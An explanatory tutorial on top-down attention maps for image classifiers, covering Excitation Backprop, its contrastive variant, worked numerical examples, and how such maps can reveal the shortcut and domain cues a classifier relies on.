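# Top-Down Attention Maps: Finding a Vision Model's Evidence and the Domain Cues It Relies On

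## Visual evidence, top-down attention and domains

An attention map is a grid of scores over a picture that shows how much each region supported one output of an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures. A top-down attention method computes the map by working backwards through the network from that output to the image. Such maps are useful because a correct label does not show what the classifier based it on. For example, a classifier might output "skateboard" for a photograph of someone riding a skateboard down a street. It could be relying on the board, or on the street if most skateboards in its training photographs were on streets. Classifiers of either kind might score equally well on similar photographs, but only one that relied on the board would still work on a catalogue picture with a white background. Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2020) also use a skateboard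 picture to introduce this problem in *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, and they call the regions on which a network bases its output its visual evidence. In practice, the evidence is whatever a particular method identifies as supporting the output, and different methods can identify different regions.

### From pixels to a class score

Most of the early work on these maps concerns convolutional neural networks. The basic unit of such a network, the neuron, computes one number from several others. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the products together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function φ:

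a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Most convolutional networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, for φ, which keeps positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. With inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −0.8 and a bias of 0.1, the sum is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the activation is 0.3. If the second input rises to 2, the sum falls to −0.5 and the activation is 0. The sign of a weight determines whether a positive input pushes the activation up or down, and some map methods treat the two cases very differently.

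Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one below. In a convolutional layer, each neuron connects to only a small patch of the input, and the layer applies the same weights at every position. Each set of weights therefore produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values wherever the input matches the pattern those weights detect. A layer has many feature maps, one for each pattern. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) note from earlier studies that low layers respond to edges and colours, and high layers to objects and body parts. The feature maps are also smaller in higher layers. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions, and each position draws on a large part of the picture, called its receptive field.

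The last layer produces one number per class, called the output score or logit. As Biparva (2019) explains in *Top-Down Selection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, logits can take any real value. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures the error on labelled pictures. Backpropagation finds which way to adjust them by applying the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the loss and working down. This gives a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes.

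After training, the same downward route can start at the "skateboard" logit instead of the loss. With the weights held fixed, it continues down to a feature map or the pixels and produces a number for every position in the picture. Depending on the method, that number can be a gradient, a share of the logit, or a probability.

### Where "top-down" comes from

The term "top-down attention" is older than these networks. Researchers who study human vision distinguish bottom-up attention, which follows the stimulus, from top-down attention, which follows a goal. Itti and Borji (2015), in *Computational models*, survey models of both. A single vertical bar among bars of another orientation draws bottom-up attention whatever the viewer wants, while top-down attention leads someone making a sandwich to look straight at the jam. The phrase "saliency map" was first used for bottom-up attention. In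 1985 Koch and Ullman proposed a single map of how conspicuous each location is, from which a winner-take-all network, a circuit that finds the largest value, picks the next place to attend to. Their map did not involve classes, but machine-learning papers now use "saliency map" for attention maps in general, including maps for one chosen class.

*Modeling Visual Attention via Selective Tuning* (Tsotsos, Culhane and colleagues, 1995) turned winner-take-all into a search that runs down through a layered model of vision. *Attending to visual motion* (Tsotsos, Liu and colleagues, 2005) explains the problem this search addresses. Neurons near the top of such a model have large, overlapping receptive fields, so one object excites many of them. The strongest response shows that something is there, but the layers below have blurred its location and extent.

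Selective Tuning recovers the location in steps. A winner-take-all process compares the responses across the whole top layer and finds the strongest. A second process compares only that winner's direct inputs, keeps the region among them that responds most strongly, and inhibits the connections that do not contribute. This repeats at each layer down to the input, leaving a path from the top response to its cause in the image, surrounded by a zone of inhibited connections. The winner can include more than one neuron. In the version that Rothenstein and Tsotsos (2014) describe in *Attentional Modulation and Selection*, every response within a margin θ of the strongest survives. With θ at 0.5 and responses of 9.0, 8.7 and 6.1, the 9.0 and the 8.7 survive. They say the idea of following connections back down the network comes from Milner and from Fukushima's Neocognitron, an early layered network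 for recognising patterns.

In Selective Tuning, the search starts from the strongest response at the top, which a task may bias. Applied to a classifier, it starts from whichever output the user selects, so the user can find the evidence for "street" in the skateboard picture as well as for "skateboard". Either way, the map only marks each location as on or off the path, so it cannot show that the board gave twice as much support as the street. Zhang and colleagues replaced the strict competition with a probabilistic one to get graded scores. Selective Tuning also differs in purpose from a classifier's attention map. It is a theory of how vision works, and its inhibition changes the network's activity until the winning neuron responds as if the attended object stood on a blank field. A classifier's attention map normally traces the support for the original output without changing it.

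None of this is the "attention" of transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many vision models. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, a token. In each layer every token yields a query, a key and a value, and the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key, the softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights mix the values. All this happens on the way up, before there is any output to start from. Shi, Darrell and Wang (2023), in *Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis*, illustrate the difference with a picture of a dog and a cat: self-attention highlights both animals, while top-down attention highlights only the one that a question is about.

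Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, go further and dispute the name "attention". They gave five families of vision transformers pictures of rows of shapes from two groups that differed in a single feature, such as hue or orientation. With few exceptions, the self-attention layers gave the two groups different scores, as one would expect of a mechanism that groups similar patches. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found this preference for similar patches mainly in early layers, and point out that dissimilar patches can supply context. Top-down methods can still be applied to transformers. Mehrani and Tsotsos observe that many published "attention maps" of transformers trace the weights back from the output token to the patches, so these maps do depend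 on an output.

### Domains, cues and shortcuts

A domain is a source or style of images with its own statistics, such as photographs, sketches or one hospital's scans. A classifier is trained on images from the source domain and has to work on images from the target domain. The difference in statistics between the two is called domain shift, and it often lowers accuracy. A domain cue is a visible feature tied to one domain, such as the plain background of computer-rendered images. Context is everything in the picture around the object.

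Zunino and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which soccer balls appear mostly on soccer fields. Grass then predicts the label about as well as the ball does, so a classifier may learn to rely on grass if that is enough for good training accuracy. It will then do badly on a ball in a living room, where the correlation no longer holds. The researchers also grant that context helps when source and target images come from similar distributions.

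*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from them. The word is also used for the cue behind such a rule, which predicts the label in training but is not part of what the label means. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to separate stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore separate them by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by position. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. No test on images with the original layout could have shown which rule it had learned, so high accuracy on a standard test set is little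 evidence of which cues a model uses.

Their medical example shows how a domain cue becomes a shortcut. A classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. If the rates had been equal, the token would still have identified the hospital but would not have helped with the diagnosis, so it would have been a domain cue but not a shortcut. A shortcut can also exist without being a domain cue. If cows stand on grass in two photo collections, grass is a shortcut for "cow" but doesn't help tell the collections apart.

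Domain analysis involves finding out what visibly separates two domains and which cues a classifier with another task, such as naming objects, uses. Both questions come from Zunino and colleagues, who wrote that finding evidence with top-down attention can be "a powerful tool for domain analysis". They studied the first with a domain discriminator, a classifier trained only to tell the domains apart, and the second with object classifiers that had different training. A cue that separates the domains may not help with naming objects. For example, a white background may identify a rendered picture at once, but it doesn't help tell cars from horses if every class has the same white background.

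### Three claims a map may have to support

How powerful the tool is depends on what one wants a map to establish, and it is easy to run three claims together.

One reading of an attention map is that the object is where the scores are high. Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in this reading. They say their goal goes beyond explaining a classifier's decisions to finding objects with a network that wasn't trained on object positions. Object outlines drawn by people are a fair test of this reading.

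Saying that the model used the highlighted region is a different claim from saying that the region contains the object. The same paper describes a classifier trained on six million web images to predict about 18,000 tags. In a picture of two adults and a child, its map for "father" fell mostly on the child. The map fails to locate the father, but it is informative about what the classifier used, since the tag may depend heavily on there being a child in the picture. A map is called faithful if it shows what the model used, and human outlines cannot measure this. A model may also be using a shortcut even when the map lands on the object. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. A map for "elephant" could cover the animal's body perfectly without showing whether shape or texture was responsible, because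 a map marks regions, not properties.

The third claim is that the output would change without the cue. This is usually the claim that matters for domain shift, because the cue is often missing in the target domain. It is also a claim about a different image from the one shown. The direct way to test it is to hide part of the image and run the classifier again. In a 2022 overview of their group's work, Bargal and Zunino describe maps built from many such trials with random masks, and report that maps of this type revealed that an object detector used ski poles to detect skis.

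A cue's share of a class's logit does not determine whether the prediction would change if the cue were removed, as an invented example shows. Suppose the last layer of a network receives two activations, 2 for "board" and 3 for "street", and computes the skateboard logit with weights 2 and 1. The logit is 4 + 3 = 7, and the street supplies about 43% of it. The only other class is "bicycle", with weights 0.5 and 1.5, so its logit is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. Without the street, the logits become 4 and 1, and "skateboard" wins by a wider margin than before. In a second network that differs only in its bicycle weights, which are 2.5 and 0, "skateboard" wins by 7 to 5 with the street in view, but "bicycle" wins by 5 to 4 without it. A map that divides up only the skateboard logit is identical for both networks.

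## Computing an attention map with Excitation Backprop

Excitation Backprop makes an attention map by passing probability from one output of a classifier down towards the image. The chosen output starts with a probability of 1. The method divides this among the neurons that excited the output, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that excited it, and so on down the network. Zhang and colleagues call the share that reaches a neuron its marginal winning probability, or MWP. The word "winning" comes from Selective Tuning's winner-take-all competition, but Excitation Backprop treats the winner as drawn at random, with stronger candidates more likely to be drawn.

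### Dividing one neuron's probability

Take a neuron i and the neurons in the layer below that feed into it. Since the method works downwards, Zhang and colleagues call i the parent and the neurons below it its children. Child j has activation aⱼ, and the connection from j to i has weight wⱼᵢ. If i has won, the probability that j wins next is

P(j | i) = Zᵢ aⱼ wⱼᵢ if wⱼᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

The factor Zᵢ makes the probabilities of the children add up to one. It equals 1 divided by the sum of aⱼwⱼᵢ over all children with non-negative weights. In the forward pass, aⱼwⱼᵢ was the amount that child j added to its parent's sum, so each child's probability is proportional to its positive contribution. A child needs both a positive weight and a positive activation to receive any probability. If the parent responds to manes but the picture has no mane, the mane neuron gets none.

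Most neurons have several parents, and a neuron's MWP is the total that it receives from all of them:

P(j) = Σᵢ P(j | i) P(i)

Excitation Backprop computes each layer's marginal winning probabilities (MWPs) from those of the layer above, so it can work down the network one layer at a time. The user supplies the probabilities at the top, usually 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. To get an attention map from a convolutional layer, Zhang and colleagues add up the MWPs of all its feature maps at each position.

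Zhang and colleagues make two assumptions about the network. The first is that activations are non-negative, which ReLUs guarantee. A negative activation with a positive weight would produce a negative probability. Because activations are non-negative, a child with a negative weight can only lower its parent's activation, so they leave such children out of the competition. The second assumption, taken from earlier studies of what neurons respond to, is that a stronger activation means a more confident detection of some visual feature. The arithmetic would work without this assumption, but the user could then learn little from a high MWP about what in the picture supported the output.

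### A network with three inputs

This example uses an invented network small enough to work through by hand. Its three inputs measure how strongly a photograph shows an animal, grass and a caption mark, such as a photographer's printed name. Their values here are 2, 3 and 1, respectively. Three hidden neurons, h1 to h3, feed an output for "horse", and all the biases are zero.

| Hidden neuron | Weight from animal | Weight from grass | Weight from mark | Activation | Weight to "horse" |
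|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 | 1 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 | −0.5 |
| h3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 | 0.4 |

The score for "horse" is 6 − 2.5 + 2 = 5.5. Its positive contributions are 6 from h1 and 2 from h3, a total of 8. So h1 receives 6/8 = 0.75 of the probability and h3 receives 2/8 = 0.25. The weight from h2 is negative, so h2 receives nothing.

One layer further down, the positive contributions to h1 are 4 from the animal and 3 from the grass, so h1 passes 4/7 of its share to the animal and 3/7 to the grass. The contributions to h3 are 2 and 3, which gives 2/5 and 3/5. The map is then:

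- animal: 0.75 × 4/7 + 0.25 × 2/5 = 0.529
- grass: 0.75 × 3/7 + 0.25 × 3/5 = 0.471
- mark: 0

The caption mark gets a zero in the map, even though it lowers the "horse" score from 7.5 to 5.5. It lowers h1 by 1, which takes 1 off the score, and raises h2 by 2, which takes off another 1 because h2 counts against "horse". The map cannot represent evidence against a class, so a region with a value of zero may be irrelevant or may lower the output.

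Leaving out negative weights also affects the map's values for the animal and the grass. The map gives them nearly equal shares, but removing the animal would lower the score by 4.8 and removing the grass would lower it by only 2.7. The difference comes from h2, which the grass excites along with h1 and h3. This cancels part of the grass's support for "horse", but the map counts only the support. In a deeper network, the rule can also miss support. If a region inhibits a neuron that inhibits the output, the region raises the score, but both connections are negative, so no probability passes along them.

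The map also doesn't show how high the score is. Suppose the weight from h2 to "horse" were −2 instead of −0.5. The score would fall to −2, making the picture poor evidence for a horse, but the map would still be 0.529, 0.471 and 0 because the rule never uses that weight. The probabilities at the top always add up to one, so a class with a very low score gets a map with the same total as the predicted class. A user therefore has to look at the class scores as well as the maps.

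### The map as a random walk

Zhang and colleagues also describe the method as a random walk through the network. A walk starts at the chosen output and moves from each neuron i to one of its children j with probability P(j | i) until it reaches the bottom layer. Of 1,000 walks from "horse" in the example, about 529 would end at the animal and 471 at the grass. The MWP of a neuron is the chance that a walk passes through it, not the chance that the region contains a horse or that the classifier is right.

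In mathematical terms the walk is an absorbing Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities until it enters a state that it cannot leave. The neurons are the states, and those in the bottom layer are the absorbing ones. Let Q be the matrix of probabilities for moves between the other, non-absorbing neurons, and R the matrix for moves from them into the absorbing ones. The chain's fundamental matrix is

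N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the expected number of visits to neuron j by a walk that starts at i. A feedforward network has no loops, so a walk visits each neuron at most once, and the expected number of visits is the same as the probability of a visit. The product NR gives the probability of ending at each absorbing neuron. In the example, a walk makes only one move before the move that ends it, so Q² is zero and N is I + Q. The row of NR for "horse" contains 0.529, 0.471 and 0. For a real network N would be enormous, but the layer-by-layer computation gives the same numbers without it.

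The Markov chain also makes it clear how the map depends on the starting probabilities. If P₀ is the row of starting probabilities and T₁, T₂ and so on are the matrices of P(j | i) for successive layers, the MWPs n layers down are

P₀T₁T₂…Tₙ

The matrices depend on the weights and the picture but not on P₀, so the map is linear in P₀. Suppose the example network also has an output for "cow" with weights 0.5, 0.6 and −0.4 from the three hidden neurons. Its map is 0.286 for the animal, 0.514 for the grass and 0.2 for the mark. Splitting the starting probability equally between "horse" and "cow" gives 0.407, 0.493 and 0.1, the average of the two maps. A single backward pass can therefore produce any weighted combination of class maps, including the differences that contrastive maps use to separate one class's evidence from shared evidence.

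Zhang and colleagues also use starting signals that cover several positions. When they run a classifier over a picture larger than its usual input, it produces a grid of scores for each class, with one score for each window of the picture. They start from the whole grid for the chosen class, so windows with higher scores count for more.

The map is linear only in this starting signal. Changing the picture changes the activations, which changes every matrix in the product, so subtracting the caption's share from a photograph's existing map does not give the map for the photograph without its caption.

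### Five steps for each layer

For a convolutional or fully connected layer, Zhang and colleagues compute all the MWPs at once:

Pₙ = Aₙ ⊙ (W⁺ (Pₙ₋₁ ⊘ (W⁺ᵀ Aₙ)))

Aₙ contains the activations of the lower layer, and Pₙ₋₁ contains the MWPs of the upper layer. W⁺ is the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and ⊙ and ⊘ are element-wise multiplication and division. Evaluating the formula from the innermost brackets outwards takes five steps. The table shows these steps for the hidden layer and the inputs of the example, where Pₙ₋₁ is 0.75, 0 and 0.25.

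| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clip the weights | Set negative weights to zero | h1: 2, 1, 0; h2: 0, 1, 2; h3: 1, 1, 0 |
| 2. Forward pass | Apply the clipped weights to the inputs | h1: 7; h2: 5; h3: 5 |
| 3. Divide | Divide each hidden neuron's MWP by its result from step 2 | h1: 0.107; h2: 0; h3: 0.05 |
| 4. Backward pass | Send these numbers down through the clipped weights | animal: 0.264; grass: 0.157; mark: 0 |
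| 5. Multiply | Multiply by the input activations | animal: 0.529; grass: 0.471; mark: 0 |

Step 2 gives 7 for h1, compared with an activation of 6 in the original forward pass, because clipping removes the mark's contribution of −1. Dividing by the stored activation of 6 would be a mistake, because the animal and the grass would then get 4/6 and 3/6 of h1's probability, which add up to more than one.

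Neural network software already implements the forward and backward passes in steps 2 and 4 for every such layer, so the method needs little new code. Facebook's PyTorch code, *Source code for torchray.attribution.excitation_backprop*, replaces only the backward function of each layer and leaves the classifier's output unchanged. It drops the bias in step 2, so a neuron's bias gets no share of the credit, and it adds 10⁻²⁰ to the divisor in step 3 to avoid dividing by zero.

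The divisor is zero when a neuron has no active child with a positive weight. Zhang and colleagues then set Zᵢ to zero, so the neuron's probability is lost and the map sums to less than one. With ReLUs, this can happen at the starting output or at a neuron that is active only because of its own positive bias.

The two passes take about twice as much computation as ordinary backpropagation through the same layers, though Zhang and colleagues save time by stopping before the bottom layer. The method can also be programmed with a modified gradient. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) points out that, with non-negative activations, the method's rule is identical to the z+ rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of rules for sharing out an output's score. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods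 for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that multiplying a modified gradient by the input gives the result of the z+ rule without any stabilising constant.

### ReLUs, pooling and other layers

A ReLU has only one child, the sum that it clips, so it passes all its probability to that sum. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) treats ReLUs this way, while Zhang and colleagues use ordinary backpropagation, which also blocks the signal at inactive ReLUs. Both methods give the same map because an inactive ReLU has an activation of zero and therefore never receives any probability.

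Pooling layers shrink a feature map by summarising small groups of neighbouring activations. Max pooling keeps the largest activation in each group, and Excitation Backprop sends all the probability to the position that supplied it. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rule applies and each position receives probability in proportion to its activation. For a group with activations of 1, 0, 3 and 0, all the probability goes to the 3 under max pooling, while under average pooling a quarter goes to the 1 and three quarters to the 3. ResNet-50 applies average pooling over the whole picture just before the class outputs, so this is where Excitation Backprop, working down from those outputs, first assigns probability to locations.

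Some layers rescale activations. Local response normalisation, for example, multiplies each activation by a positive factor that depends on its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues ignore this factor and pass the probability through unchanged. Facebook's code does the same for batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each feature map by amounts fixed after training. Where batch normalisation directly follows a convolution, ignoring a positive factor makes no difference, because it multiplies all of a neuron's incoming weights equally and cancels out when the shares are made to add up to one. Ignoring a negative factor changes the result, because a negative factor turns excitatory connections into inhibitory ones. The CLEVR-XAI researchers tried merging the two layers into a single linear layer before applying their rules, which accounts for the sign.

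Residual networks such as ResNet-50 need one more rule because their skip connections add a block's input to its output. Ordinary backpropagation copies the full signal to both branches, which would double the total probability at every block. Facebook's code instead divides the probability in proportion to the two values being added. The block's value comes from a batch normalisation layer with no ReLU after it, so it can be negative. If the skip connection carries 5 and the block adds −2, the sum is 3 and the shares are 5/3 and −2/3. These still add up to one, but they are not probabilities, so this step can't be read as part of a random walk. It therefore helps to check how two programs handle these layers before attributing a difference between their maps to the classifier.

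### Activations that can be negative

Activation functions other than the ReLU can produce negative values. One example is tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues extend the method to functions with a lower limit by shifting the activations until none is negative. If m is the lower limit, the rule for non-negative weights becomes

P(j | i) = Zᵢ (aⱼ − m) wⱼᵢ

with Zᵢ recalculated from the shifted values. An activation of −0.4 from tanh turns into −0.4 + 1 = 0.6. The 2016 preprint has a plus sign here. It defines a symbol λ as the minimum value of the function and then adds λ to the activation, which would give −1.4. The formula works only if λ stands for the size of the minimum, 1 in this case.

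The shift keeps the probabilities valid but changes their meaning. A tanh neuron with an activation of 0 adds nothing to its parent's sum, yet after the shift it has a value of 1 and takes a share of the probability. A neuron's share is therefore no longer closely linked to its contribution, so the probabilities are harder to interpret than in the ReLU version.

Pixels raise the same difficulty because classifiers usually subtract the average colour of the training images from each picture, which makes many input values negative. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop the computation at a convolutional or pooling layer instead of propagating to the pixels.

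### Choosing the layer to stop at

Stopping early saves time, but the choice of layer also affects what the map shows. Zhang and colleagues show this with maps for "tabby cat" from five pooling layers of VGG16, a standard convolutional network. The higher layers have large receptive fields, so their maps cover large areas and locate them only roughly. The lower layers locate small features more precisely.

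But those small features are edges and colours rather than objects, and a sharp map of edges may be harder to interpret than a coarse one that covers the cat's head. Going further down also means applying the rule more times. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that a long chain of such non-negative matrices tends towards a rank-one matrix, which gives nearly the same map whatever output the computation starts from.

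In their tests of how well the maps locate objects, Zhang and colleagues used held-out images to choose a layer for each network. For VGG16, they chose the fourth of five pooling layers, which has 14 by 14 positions for a 224 by 224 pixel image. For GoogleNet, another standard network, they chose the second pooling layer. They then enlarged the maps to the size of the image by smooth interpolation. Interpolation adds no information, so although the enlarged maps look smooth, the edges of highlighted areas are no more exact than the original grid.

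The choice of layer made little difference. Using the contrastive version of the method on GoogleNet, they compared layers with 56, 14 and 7 positions along the shorter side of the picture. They measured accuracy by how often the highest point of the map fell on the named object. It hardly changed between the two finer layers and dropped slightly at the coarsest, which they attributed mainly to its low resolution.

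Maps made from plain gradients failed at that coarsest layer. Only average pooling and the class weights lie above it, so for a standard-size image the gradient is the same at every position of a feature map and cannot show location. Excitation Backprop avoids this problem because its last step multiplies by the activations of the layer where it stops.

These experiments scored layers by how well their maps located objects. Someone looking for domain cues may need a different layer. A 7 by 7 map could be too coarse to separate a small metal token on an X-ray from the tissue around it, but it should still show a difference in overall setting, such as grass versus a living room. Comparing maps from two or three layers takes little compute and shows whether the highlighted region depends on the layer.

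### Recurrent networks and video

For a video classifier, we want to know when the evidence appeared as well as where. Many video classifiers use a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information from each step to the next. The usual designs, including the long short-term memory network (LSTM), contain tanh functions, which can output negative values and so violate the assumption of non-negative activations. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2017) replaces tanh with ReLUs rather than shifting the activations, and reports similar performance on action recognition and captioning. Because this changes the classifier itself, the resulting maps describe the ReLU version and may not hold for an already trained tanh network.

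Their action classifier runs VGG16 on every frame and feeds the results into an LSTM. The backward pass starts at the chosen action in the last time step and moves back through the earlier steps, leaving some probability at each frame. Bargal and colleagues then normalise over time as well as space. If Pᵗ(j) is the probability at neuron j for frame t, they divide it by the total over all frames and neurons:

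Pᵗ(j) / Σₜ Σⱼ Pᵗ(j)

The scores across all frames now sum to one. If three frames had totals of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 before this step, they have 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 after it. Ordinary Excitation Backprop then continues down through VGG16 for each frame separately. Each frame's map shows where the evidence lies, and the sum of its scores shows how much that frame counted compared with the others. For captions, the pass starts at the time step when the network produced the chosen word.

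The researchers tested the maps on about 3,000 videos in which people had drawn boxes around whoever was performing the action. The highest point of the map fell inside the box 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.8% when they applied Excitation Backprop to an image classifier one frame at a time. The two classifiers recognised actions about equally well, with accuracies of 83.3% and 83.5%, so the gain probably doesn't come from a better classifier. However, the test only measures how well the maps find people, so a map that pointed to the waves in a surfing video would count as a miss.

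## Separating the evidence for one class from shared evidence

When a picture contains two kinds of object, the MWP maps for the two classes often look much the same. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" also has high values on the zebra, so a user can't tell from it which animal the "elephant" output depended on. To fix this, they compute a second map, for "not elephant", and subtract it from the first. They call the result a contrastive MWP map, or c-MWP.

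### Why maps for different classes look alike

Other pictures give similar results to the zebra photograph. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) applied the z+ rule, which is the same as Excitation Backprop's, to three standard networks. For each picture, it made one map for each of the three highest-scoring classes and a fourth for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) used the same rule to compare maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes in VGG16, and found an average correlation of 0.99.

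Gu and colleagues trace the similarity to the forward pass. The picture determines which neurons are active and which positions max pooling selects, whatever class the user chooses, so every class's map has to use the same neurons. This explains where a map can have non-zero values, but not why the values are so close between classes. In the example network, "horse" and "cow" start from the same active neurons, yet the caption mark's value is 0 in the "horse" map and 0.2 in the "cow" map.

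What the neurons respond to probably explains the rest. A neuron that detects four-legged bodies would support both "zebra" and "elephant", and it would send probability to both animals whichever output the user chose. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) found that features become less class-specific closer to the input. A map traced further down therefore passes more through neurons that many classes share.

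### Building the contrastive map

Zhang and colleagues define a dual output for each class output, with incoming weights that are the negatives of the original ones. A neuron that lowers the "elephant" score therefore raises the "not elephant" score. The dual output exists only for the calculation, so the classifier needs no retraining.

Let T₁ be the matrix of probabilities for moves out of the original outputs and T̄₁ the corresponding matrix for the dual outputs. The two calculations share every matrix below the top layer, so the difference between the maps is

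P₀(T₁ − T̄₁)T₂…Tₙ

One can therefore subtract at the top and send the signed result down in a single pass. The last step sets negative values to zero.

In the example network, the weights from h1, h2 and h3 to "horse" are 1, −0.5 and 0.4, so the weights to the dual output, "not horse", are −1, 0.5 and −0.4. Only the weight from h2 is positive, so h2 receives all the probability. It passes 3/5 to the grass and 2/5 to the mark.

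| Map | Animal | Grass | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Horse" | 0.529 | 0.471 | 0 |
| "Not horse" | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Difference | 0.529 | −0.129 | −0.400 |
| Contrastive map | 0.529 | 0 | 0 |

The signed values in the hidden layer are 0.75, −1 and 0.25. Nothing cancels there, because a weight and its negative can't both be positive, so each hidden neuron receives probability from at most one output. The cancelling happens one layer down, because the grass excites h2 as well as h1 and h3.

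Both maps normally sum to one, so the differences sum to zero, and some of them must be positive unless the two maps are identical. The total that remains after the last step is 0.529 here, but it varies between pictures, from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps with no overlap.

Facebook's code gets the same result in a slightly longer way. It flips the signs of the last layer's weights, runs the method down to a layer the user selects, and stores the values there. Then it restores the weights, runs the method again, and subtracts the stored values when it reaches that layer. At the end, it adds up all the feature maps at each position and then sets negative totals to zero. If one feature map has 0.03 at some position and another has −0.05, the position gets 0, whereas setting negative values to zero in each feature map before adding would leave 0.03.

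### How a background cue can disappear

The contrastive map for "horse" contains only the animal, although the grass also supports "horse" in this network. Without the grass, the score would fall by 2.7. A region stays in the map only if its share of the support exceeds its share of the opposition. The grass has 47% of the support and 60% of the opposition, so it doesn't appear in the map.

The contributions in favour of "horse" add up to 8 and those against it to 2.5, but these shares don't reflect that difference because both outputs start with a probability of 1. If the weight from h2 to "horse" were −0.01 instead of −0.5, the contributions against it would total only 0.05, and the contrastive map would be the same. Weighting the two original maps by their totals, 8 and 2.5, before subtracting gives 8 × 0.471 − 2.5 × 0.6 = 2.27 for the grass and 4.23 for the animal, so the grass would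 keep about a third of the positive total.

The signed differences contain more information, but a negative difference doesn't establish that a region counts against the class. The caption mark, with a difference of −0.4, does lower the score, while the grass raises it despite also having a negative difference.

Contrast can also reveal a cue. The weights to "cow" are 0.5, 0.6 and −0.4, so "not cow" sends all its probability through h3, which gives 0.4 to the animal and 0.6 to the grass. Subtracting these from the "cow" map of 0.286, 0.514 and 0.2 leaves −0.114 for the animal, −0.086 for the grass and 0.2 for the caption mark. Only the caption mark stays positive, though it had the lowest value in the plain map and would have been easy to overlook.

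For domain analysis, it is worth computing both the plain and the contrastive map. A background that appears behind every class in a domain is likely to excite both neurons that count for a given class and neurons that count against it, so the subtraction may well remove it from the contrastive map. Someone who looked only at that map might conclude that the classifier ignores the background. A cue that goes with one class, like the caption mark, is more likely to remain. A region that is bright in the plain map but missing from the contrastive one may be a cue that several classes share, and is worth testing directly.

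### The link to class activation maps

Contrastive maps have a close relative in the class activation map, or CAM. CAM applies to networks that average each of the last feature maps over the whole picture and then compute the class scores with a single layer of weights. GoogleNet and ResNet-50 both have this form. If Aₖ(u) is the activation of feature map k at position u, and wₖ is its weight for the class, then

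CAM(u) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u)

Splitting this sum by the sign of the weights makes the connection visible. Let S⁺(u) be the sum over the positive weights, and S⁻(u) the size of the sum over the negative ones. CAM is then S⁺(u) − S⁻(u). Excitation Backprop first divides the probability among the feature maps in proportion to their positive contributions, and then divides each feature map's share among positions in proportion to activation. The average activation of the feature map cancels out between the two steps, which leaves S⁺(u)/T⁺, where T⁺ is the total of S⁺ over all positions. The dual output gives S⁻(u)/T⁻ in the same way. At this layer, before negative values are set to zero, the contrastive map is therefore

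S⁺(u)/T⁺ − S⁻(u)/T⁻

Both methods use the same support and opposition, but the contrastive map rescales them to equal totals, which is the step that removed the grass. For a class with a clearly positive score, T⁺ is usually larger than T⁻, so the rescaling gives the opposition more weight than it has in CAM. With totals of 8 and 2.5, as for "horse", the opposition would count 3.2 times as much.

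A dual output doesn't improve CAM, because negating the weights negates the map, and subtracting the negated map only doubles every value. CAM's use of negative weights also doesn't guarantee different maps for similar classes. *CAPE* (2024) gives the example of a Siberian husky, for which CAM highlights similar regions under "husky" and "Alaskan malamute", a similar-looking breed.

### Other choices of contrast

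Zhang and colleagues define "not horse" using only the weights into the "horse" output, so it involves no other class. Gu and colleagues tried this version and a second one, in which they spread the target's score evenly over all the other classes and used the resulting map as the contrast.

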